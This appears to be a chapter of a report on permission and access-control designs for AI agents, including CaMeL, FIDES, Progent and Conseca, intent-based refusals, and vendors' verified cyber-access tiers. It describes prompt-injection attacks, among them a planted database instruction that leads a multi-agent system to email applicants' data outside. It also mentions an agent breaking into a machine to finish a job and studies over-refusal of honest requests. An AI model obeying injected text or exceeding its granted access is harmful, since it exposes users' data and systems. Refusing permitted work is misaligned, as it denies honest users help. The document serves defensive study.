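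In 1999 Linux began to divide root's powers into separate units called "capabilities", although they are not tokens that name an object. A web server that needs to use a reserved network port can now have that power and none of root's others.

Linux divides root privileges into about 40 capabilities, and a developer who adds a privileged feature has to choose one to control it. Developers chose CAP_SYS_ADMIN so often that it now covers mounting disks, changing the computer's name and many other unrelated jobs. The Linux manual describes it as "the new root" and advises developers to avoid it. An agent's shell tool could easily become a similarly broad permission. A company might limit its agent's email tool, but the agent could bypass those limits by sending an email with a shell command.

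Phone makers left more of the choice to users. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android later began asking users for sensitive permissions while the app is running.

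In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed "user-driven access control", in which the operating system infers permission from something the user is already doing. For example, when someone picks a photo in a window that the operating system controls, the app gets that photo and no others. The user doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt, and the app can't pick a photo on the user's behalf.

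This would suit some of an agent's work. In case A, the owner could tick ten machines on a list, and the system would let the agent log in to them until the evening. In case C, the owner picked only the supplier's document, so the agent would have no access to the machines. But people often delegate a job because they don't know which files or machines it involves, so they can't pick them in advance.

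### How CaMeL keeps outside text out of the plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, applies ideas from operating-system security to agents. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder.
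2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model can't read it.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter keeps tags on each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
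5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy may allow emails only to trusted addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for tags that describe data. Unlike an operating system's capability tokens, these tags don't themselves give the agent a right to act.

An injected instruction in the email can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the email. But the instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design had two models but no tags, so it was vulnerable to this attack. CaMeL's policy check is meant to catch it.

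In case C, the supplier's document therefore couldn't add a password scan to the job of entering delivery dates. The supplier could still give a false date, and the agent would enter it.

Each of CaMeL's policy checks covers only one tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing, a rule CaMeL has no natural way to express. CaMeL might also run a long program before a check shows that the last step lacks a required approval. The paper's extension checks the whole program before it runs and, if it finds a violation, prompts the model to repair the program.

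Someone also has to write the policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of one of its comparisons because the test would have required replacing the core of the defence. It also leaves out ROPE, which allows sensitive details in a tool call only if they come from a trusted source. ROPE would have required a new list of sensitive details, and new software to trace them, for 349 test environments.

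### When one protected agent instructs another

Many companies now divide a job among several agents, which can undo CaMeL's protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent kept this text from its own planner but included it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added a step and emailed the details to the outside address.

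Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They give agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each job. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
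|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed, and that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model covered in large-scale tests. The researchers also left the policy checks off, so the figures measure the effect of separating plans from data, not the effect of the tags.

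The protection made the agents less useful. On another benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. The restrictions seem to affect stronger models less, but losing about one task in seven is still a lot for a company that depends on its agent.

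### Tracking where information came from

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that can plan as it goes. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it.

When the agent combines data, it also combines the labels. Anything partly based on untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

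{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

FIDES can then enforce two basic rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES, like CaMeL, hides untrusted results from the planner to keep its context trusted. But the planner can choose to open a hidden result. If it does, its context becomes untrusted, and the first rule blocks consequential actions from then on. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any of three emails requests a meeting. An attacker might still change the answer, but a "yes" or "no" is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

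In case C, the agent could open the supplier's document, but FIDES would then block a password scan.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. Excluding attacks the benchmark had misjudged, 152 succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded. The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks the agents completed without attacks.

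| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks alone cut the basic agent's average from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's result on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

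FIDES often failed tasks because it enforced its rules. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. The user wanted the file to influence the agent, but the labels record only where the text came from.

The labels also can't guarantee good judgement. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious, and changed the password without opening the hidden description of the payment. FIDES allowed this because the decision hadn't used any untrusted data.

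### Rules that can't expand without approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tools without tracking its data. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their settings, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A language model can draft the policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more.

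The main safeguard is how Progent handles these changes. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy allows, and A(P′) is the set that the proposed policy would allow, the change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow anything that the old one didn't without approval. Progent checks for expansions with a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold.

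For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs approval to read the inbox and post the summary. One of the emails it then reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model that drafts the policy may follow this instruction and propose permission to send the email, but that would expand the agent's permissions again and so would also need approval.

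The 1976 theorem doesn't prevent this comparison, because Progent checks which individual calls a policy allows now. That is much easier than determining where a long series of calls could lead.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the language model wrote the rules, not the guarantee against unapproved expansion. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

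*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text could cause an update that loosens those policies. The approval step addresses the second problem only if whoever approves the expansion notices something is wrong. Progent also did much worse on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks.

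### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Commercial agents mostly rely on simpler protections. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot Chat can use read-only tools in Microsoft's code editor without asking the user but must ask before using others. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask for confirmation before some consequential actions.

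People may stop reading permission requests if they see too many. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But if nearly every request is harmless, users have little reason to examine the next one closely.

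A sandbox can reduce permission requests by letting an agent work freely within a restricted area. In October 2025 Anthropic added one to Claude Code, its coding agent, to limit which files the agent could change and which internet addresses it could contact. The company said this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

A sandbox can fail if it is misconfigured, as happened when Anthropic's models got internet access during a security test. Even a perfect sandbox, if it always lets the agent reach the company's machines because the audit in case A requires it, also lets the agent reach them in cases C and D.

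Kolluri and colleagues suggest judging security systems partly by how often they need human intervention. Their agent, built on FIDES, takes the security rules into account when planning. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human intervention, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that required approval before every consequential action.

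Their agent can also ask the user to "endorse" a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves nine requests, but if an attacker has slipped an eleventh job into the email, a user who endorses the email without reading it carefully authorises that job too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would spot and stop attacks, so their results don't show how often real users would make this mistake.

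### Leaving an ability out of the model

The bluntest form of capability-based permission is to build a model that can't do a dangerous task. Developers can try this by removing text on the relevant subject from the training data, or by training a finished model to "unlearn" it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models then did poorly on questions about biological threats but about as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of extra training intended to restore the missing knowledge. Filtering the data has an advantage over a refusal, because someone who downloads a model can't prompt it to use knowledge it doesn't have. But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their context, and an agent with a web browser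 may be able to find that information.

This approach works best for specialised knowledge that few honest users need. It would be a poor way to prevent the password scan, because any model that can write a simple program and knows some common passwords can try them on a list of machines. Removing these abilities would make the agent much worse at ordinary programming and rule out the audit in case A.

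### Least privilege when nobody knows the task

Least privilege is easiest to apply when a program has one job, but a general agent's job isn't known until someone assigns it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that a fixed set of permissions broad enough for every job an agent might be given will often be too broad for its current one.

The best response is to grant permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for giving employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when someone assigns it. The agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable or devious it is.

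*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends limiting an agent's permissions to its current task and requiring explicit approval for anything beyond it. *SkillScope* (2026) applies this idea to "skills", packages that add functions to an agent. Per-task permissions would prevent the hijacked scan in case C. They would also prevent the break-in in case D if the original task didn't include the locked machine.

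This answers the objection for jobs that users can describe clearly. For a vague request such as "find out why the invoices are late", someone or something still has to decide which records the agent needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task's boundaries can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended. It recommends that researchers measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the number of attacks prevented.

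A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by using less general agents. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, welcomes a paper by 11 researchers that proposes designs that deliberately stop agents from solving "arbitrary tasks". That may be the right choice for an agent that only answers customers' questions about deliveries, but it does little to help a company that bought a general agent because it couldn't predict which tasks it would need done.

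### Why case B passes every check

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all assume that the user is honest. In case B, the owner gives the agent the addresses of a competitor's machines and asks it to test their passwords. CaMeL's privileged model can write a program for the test because the request comes from the user. FIDES would treat the addresses as trusted for the same reason and let the agent report the results to the owner. Progent would allow login attempts on those machines because the task requires them. If the agent asks for confirmation, it asks the owner, who requested the test.

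The model might refuse based on its judgement of the request, but that wouldn't limit what the agent can reach. Progent lets several parties add permanent rules in order of priority, so it can include a rule that the owner can't overrule. The agent's vendor could use this to forbid password tests on any machine whose owner hasn't agreed to them.

The vendor would then need evidence of that agreement. Companies that issue security certificates for websites have a similar problem, and one way they solve it is to ask the applicant to place a particular file on the site. A vendor could require the same before a password test. Placing the file shows control of a machine, which isn't quite the same as ownership, and some machines have no suitable place for a file, but the owner in case B would probably fail this check.

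The file would act as a capability token from whoever controls the machine. A weak password is a poor substitute because anyone can guess it, and Saltzer and Schroeder require the ticket to be unforgeable. The check would also have to run outside the agent, in software that the user can't change, so it wouldn't restrict anyone who runs a downloaded model.

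## Permission by intent

None of the limits on the agent's reach stops the owner in case B, because none depends on why the owner wants a competitor's passwords tested. Under intent-based permission, the agent may run a password scan for someone who plans to fix the weak passwords but should refuse the same scan for someone who plans to use them.

"Intent" here covers both whether the user means harm and what the user wants done. The second matters even if the user is honest, because a system can use it to limit the agent's rights to what the job requires.

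### How much intent does a rule need?

Criminal lawyers divide intent into degrees. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, uses four states of mind. The table applies them to an owner whose password scan reaches a competitor's machines.

| Degree | The Code's test, roughly | The owner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to cause the harm | Wants to get into the competitor's machines |
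| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the harm will follow | Only wants to try out a new scanning tool, but knows whose machines these are |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Uses an old address list and suspects that some machines have changed hands, but doesn't check |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | Never thinks about the age of the list |

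The competitor suffers the same intrusion each time. A rule against only purposeful harm would let the second owner go ahead, so a permission rule has to cover knowledge as well. It should probably cover recklessness too, which is the minimum the Code requires for a crime when a statute doesn't specify a degree of culpability. The Code also treats people as knowing a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe otherwise, so owners can't protect themselves by deliberately not finding out.

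A permission rule can require less proof than a criminal court does. A court needs strong proof because it decides after the act and can send someone to prison. An agent decides before it acts, and it can do something between obeying and refusing, such as asking who owns the machines if the addresses look out of date. An honest but careless owner would then check the list, and a reckless one would have to check it or lie.

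### Fitting an agent's rights to the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, deal with the question of what the user wants. They point out that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on what the email contains and why the user wants it gone. Nobody can write rules in advance for every such situation, so their system, Conseca, writes a new policy for each request:

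1. The user makes a request. A language model receives it along with the manuals for the agent's tools, some example policies and "trusted context", meaning information that the developer thinks attackers can't alter.
2. The model writes a policy. For each tool command, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what details the command may contain, and why.
3. The agent proposes an action, and ordinary software compares it with the policy. If the policy doesn't allow the action, the software blocks it and passes the written reason to the agent, which can try something else.
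4. If the policy does allow the action, the agent carries it out, reads the result and proposes the next one.

In Conseca, the model that writes the policy never reads emails from strangers, so an instruction in one of those emails can't loosen the policy. The planner can read everything and change its plan along the way, but the policy limits what it can do. CaMeL instead keeps text from strangers away from the model that plans the job.

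In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. This is a sensible first attempt, but it would block a reply to a colleague under the subject "Server down", and an injected instruction could still get the agent to send a confidential file to the wrong colleague.

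Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, on 20 office tasks they had written themselves. They ran each task five times.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is based on one planted email, which told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. The result is encouraging but limited, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call it preliminary.

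The policy's safety and usefulness depend on which information the developer trusts. The prototype trusted file and folder names, but a stranger who sends an attachment usually chooses its name, and Tenable's attack on GitHub Copilot Chat worked through a file name. If the developer trusts less, the model has to write its policy with less information. It can't predict which actions to allow when a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", because the policy has to exist before anyone opens the email.

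Conseca also checks each action separately, so it can't distinguish one harmless email from the thousandth in a flood. Later systems address some of these limits. Progent can revise its policy during a job, but someone must approve any expansion, and CaMeLoT checks a whole program before running it.

Like CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, Conseca assumes the user is honest, so it wouldn't protect the competitor in case B. Inferring the owner's intent more accurately would only match the agent's permissions more closely to what the attack needs.

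### What evidence is there of bad intent?

To judge whether a user means harm, a vendor can consider the wording of the request, the account's history, and the user's stated purpose and verified identity.

Wording is the easiest sign of intent to check and to change. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model two questions about igniting a firework mixture from a distance. Both asked for the same technical figures, but the model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the mixture.

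A user's history is harder to fake. Someone who has spent a month repairing a company's servers is more believable as its auditor than someone who opened an account this morning. But every honest customer starts without a history, and anyone who steals an account gets its owner's history. The vendor also has to keep records to check a user's history. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that customers who don't let the company retain their data might face limits on its more permissive models. It added that OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose when a request comes through another company's platform.

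A declared purpose is much better evidence of bad intent than of good. People seldom announce a plan to commit a crime unless they mean it or are joking, but anyone can claim a harmless purpose. That claim needs other evidence to support it, as under the weapons conventions. A declaration can still be useful later, because an owner who signs a false statement gives the vendor a clear reason to close the account.

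Verifying a user's identity doesn't reveal their intent, but it can help indirectly. Users whom the vendor can trace have more to lose from misuse, and the vendor can give wider access to groups in which misuse is rare.

### Why most refusals fall on honest users

Suppose one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier labels both malicious and honest requests correctly 95% of the time. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious and 99,900 are honest. The classifier refuses 95 of the malicious requests and 4,995 of the honest ones. Honest users therefore receive 4,995 of the 5,090 refusals, or about 98%.

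If p is the malicious share of requests, the honest share of refusals is

0.05(1 − p) / [0.05(1 − p) + 0.95p]

The next table uses the same classifier on groups with different values of p. The rates are assumptions chosen to show the effect.

| Malicious requests in the group | Honest requests refused, per 100,000 | Malicious requests refused, per 100,000 | Honest share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
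| 1 in 10,000 | about 5,000 | about 10 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,995 | 95 | 98.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,950 | 950 | 83.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |

When one request in 1,000 is malicious, the classifier refuses about 53 honest requests for each malicious one, so about 98% of its refusals are mistakes. It can still be useful, and the vendor should accept those mistakes if stopping an attack is worth more than 53 interruptions. It probably is for requests that could lead to an epidemic, but probably isn't for most questions about passwords.

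Suppose a vendor verifies a group of security professionals, among whom only one request in 10,000 is malicious. The classifier would refuse more than 500 of their honest requests for each malicious one, so the vendor has a good reason to switch it off for them. But about 10 malicious requests in every 100,000 would then get through, compared with 5 from the general public with the classifier on. Verification would have to be very selective to make the unfiltered group as safe as the filtered public, because only one request in 20,000 could be malicious, which is 5% of the public's share. The vendor may reasonably accept a higher rate of misuse because of the good the professionals do.

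Combining evidence helps if the pieces are independent. A malicious request is 19 times as likely as an honest one to trigger this classifier (95% against 5%). One warning raises the chance of malice from 0.1% to about 2%. A second warning from an equally accurate, independent source raises it to 27%, and a third to 87%. But the user controls both the wording and the declared purpose, so a careful liar can make both look innocent. The user's history and identity add more because they are harder to fake.

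### Requests that hide their purpose

In a benchmark such as AgentHarm, the user's malice is plain from the task. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested what happens when it isn't. They wrote 375 harmful tasks with three levels of concealment, and 60 harmless ones for comparison. For nearly every model and task length, agents refused less often when the harmful purpose was better hidden. Making a task longer did not reliably hide the harm, and some agents refused long tasks more often, which the researchers attribute to poor planning rather than better judgement.

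Overall, GPT-5 refused 78% of the harmful tasks and 8% of the harmless ones when it had to choose its own tools. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, about 99% of refusals at those rates would go to honest users. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 2% of the harmless tasks, but it refused just 39% of the harmful ones. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Before the harmful tasks began, the researchers also asked the models whether each task could cause harm, and the models rated the probability above 99%. Asking this question as a separate step before an agent starts work might therefore help. But the researchers report ratings only for harmful tasks, and a model that rated every task as harmful would have produced the same result.

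Their tests hid the purpose within a single task. A user can also divide a harmful goal among separate requests that each look innocent. No classifier can detect this by judging requests one at a time, because no single request contains the evidence. A vendor would have to compare requests over time, which again means keeping records, and it still wouldn't know what the user had asked other vendors.

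### OpenAI's move to judging the output

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it had changed its training method for GPT-5, for reasons the firework questions illustrate. Its earlier models were trained to classify a request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues call this brittle, especially for dual-use subjects, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. The new method, "safe completions", trains the model to base its response on how much the answer would help someone do harm. For example, the model can answer a question about how thieves steal cars with a broad overview of well-known methods.

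The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and some alternatives. It then practises on many prompts, and a reward shapes its behaviour. The reward for each answer is

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it helps nobody. If a full answer would violate the policy, the model does best by offering something useful within the limits.

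Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, they also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained to give safe completions was more helpful. It was also safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal acts.

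Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of this version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found this version's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's more helpful in 30%. The mistakes were also less serious. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

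Intent still matters under this method. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information it would give anyone else. Later researchers have tried to combine refusals with more useful answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the model's refusals but steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

The method makes GPT-5 less useful to honest experts. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for igniting the firework mixture and suggested official standards, manufacturers' data and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed technician would get the same reply as a bomber, because the method is designed not to depend on telling them apart.

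Safe completions also suit text better than actions, because an answer can be made less detailed, while a login attempt either happens or doesn't. In case A, the agent could give the owner general advice about passwords, but the owner would still not have an audit.

### Verified access for security work

Security professionals often need the details that a safe completion leaves out. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates from the leading models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both set up programmes that relax safeguards for people and organisations they have vetted.

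In April, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By the end of the year, both companies had access tiers. OpenAI's are called Daybreak Blue and Red, and Anthropic's are called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

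| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and vulnerability research, with specialised models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
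| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows Anthropic a government photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw, or with an accreditation such as the NCSC's CHECK scheme. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a real security programme, provide evidence of the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The company must also declare that it uses background checks and limits outgoing network connections.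 Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how approval changes a model's response. When someone asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the ordinary model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model writes the demonstration and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. When the user then asks to try it on a live internet address, the model declines, but the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber writes a program for attacking the address and tests it on a local copy.

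The differences between tiers can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out requests for advanced work such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removed the filters around the model but not the model's trained refusals. These figures measure the models' willingness to carry out requests and don't show how well either tier separates honest users from dishonest ones.

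Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference in every tier, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI prohibits dual-use activity "carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", so even a well-meaning tester breaks the rule by accessing another company's machines without permission.

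These exclusions don't always hold. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting Anthropic's approval within days, with a warning that writing ransomware was still forbidden, but Claude Code then wrote some.

### Objections to verified access

One objection is that much of the evidence consists of statements nobody can verify. A company can say that its tests are authorised and then test a competitor. Anthropic partly addresses this by preferring evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and it doesn't usually accept a LinkedIn profile. Both vendors can also monitor what approved users do and withdraw their access. These measures make it harder for a criminal to pose as a testing firm. They do less to stop a real firm from testing machines without permission, because the evidence concerns the firm and not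 each machine it tests. In OpenAI's example of the live address, nothing in the printed request showed who owned the address.

Verification can go wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical error in its checks, removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue and told them to apply again. Thieves might also steal a verified account, so individual members must protect theirs with a physical security key.

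Privacy is a second concern. TechRadar reported that some Claude users were worried about what would happen to their identity documents. Anthropic says that its contractor Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie, and that contracts limit the use of this data to verification and fraud prevention. The contracts address misuse by Persona, but they can't rule out theft of the documents. OpenAI also uses Persona (Willison, 2026).

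Monitoring raises a separate privacy problem. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, and a security team's conversations may describe unfixed flaws. The company plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the risk for large customers but probably not for an independent researcher.

The objection about unequal access is harder to answer. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and a security key, and must live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. If verification fails, support staff can't overrule the result or give details of the checks. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's upper two tiers, although independent researchers find many serious flaws. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed further reasons for rejecting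 an organisation, including the laws where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

Some of these criteria have nothing to do with the applicant's intent. An honest researcher loses access because the vendor associates their country with risk. The vendor is applying the base-rate calculation to people. This may reduce misuse overall, but it is unfair to the honest members of an excluded group in a way that misjudging one request is not.

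OpenAI responded to this concern in April, saying that it doesn't want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and that clear criteria and automatic checks are less arbitrary than staff decisions. This is a fair defence of published requirements, but a weaker defence of a refusal the company won't explain, because the applicant can't tell whether it applied the criteria correctly.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another approach, in which customers get results without direct access to the model. They can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it to write an attack. This lets the vendor serve more people without judging each one's intent. The vendor still has to consider whose code it is scanning, because an attacker could also use a description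 of an unfixed flaw.

### The four cases

The table applies the two meanings of intent, and verified identity, to the company's agent.

| Case | Does the user mean harm? | Rights fitted to the request | Verified identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: audit of the company's machines | No, but the agent may refuse anyway | Allow the scan | Makes a mistaken refusal less likely |
| B: attack on a competitor | Yes, if the agent can tell | Allow the attack | Keeps out many attackers, but not a verified owner who lies about the target |
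| C: scan set off by a supplier's document | No | Block the scan | No protection |
| D: break-in to finish a job | No | Block the break-in, unless the request covered that machine | No protection |

In case A, verification helps only if the owner can get it. Guessing passwords and logging in would probably count as penetration testing, which requires Red Team Access. When a company relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply, so a small company might have to hire a firm for an audit its own agent could do.

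Case B is the only one in which judging the user could prevent the harm. This works best when the user is careless enough to mention that the machines belong to a competitor. If the user doesn't say whose machines they are, the agent needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the proof of control that website certificate companies ask for, so that it can check a fact about the machines instead of judging the user's intent.

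No user is malicious in cases C and D. The owner is honest, so even a perfect test of the owner's intent would allow the harm. Rights fitted to the job can still block both actions, as other per-task permissions would.

Verified access could make these two cases worse. A model's tendency to refuse password attacks may sometimes stop an injected scan or an agent's own break-in. If the vendor has reduced refusals because the owner is trustworthy, the agent is also more likely to carry out the supplier's instruction. OpenAI accepts that reduced safeguards bring risks from "misuse or misalignment". It advises Daybreak customers to run agents in isolated environments, to specify which systems they may touch, and to have software review risky actions first.

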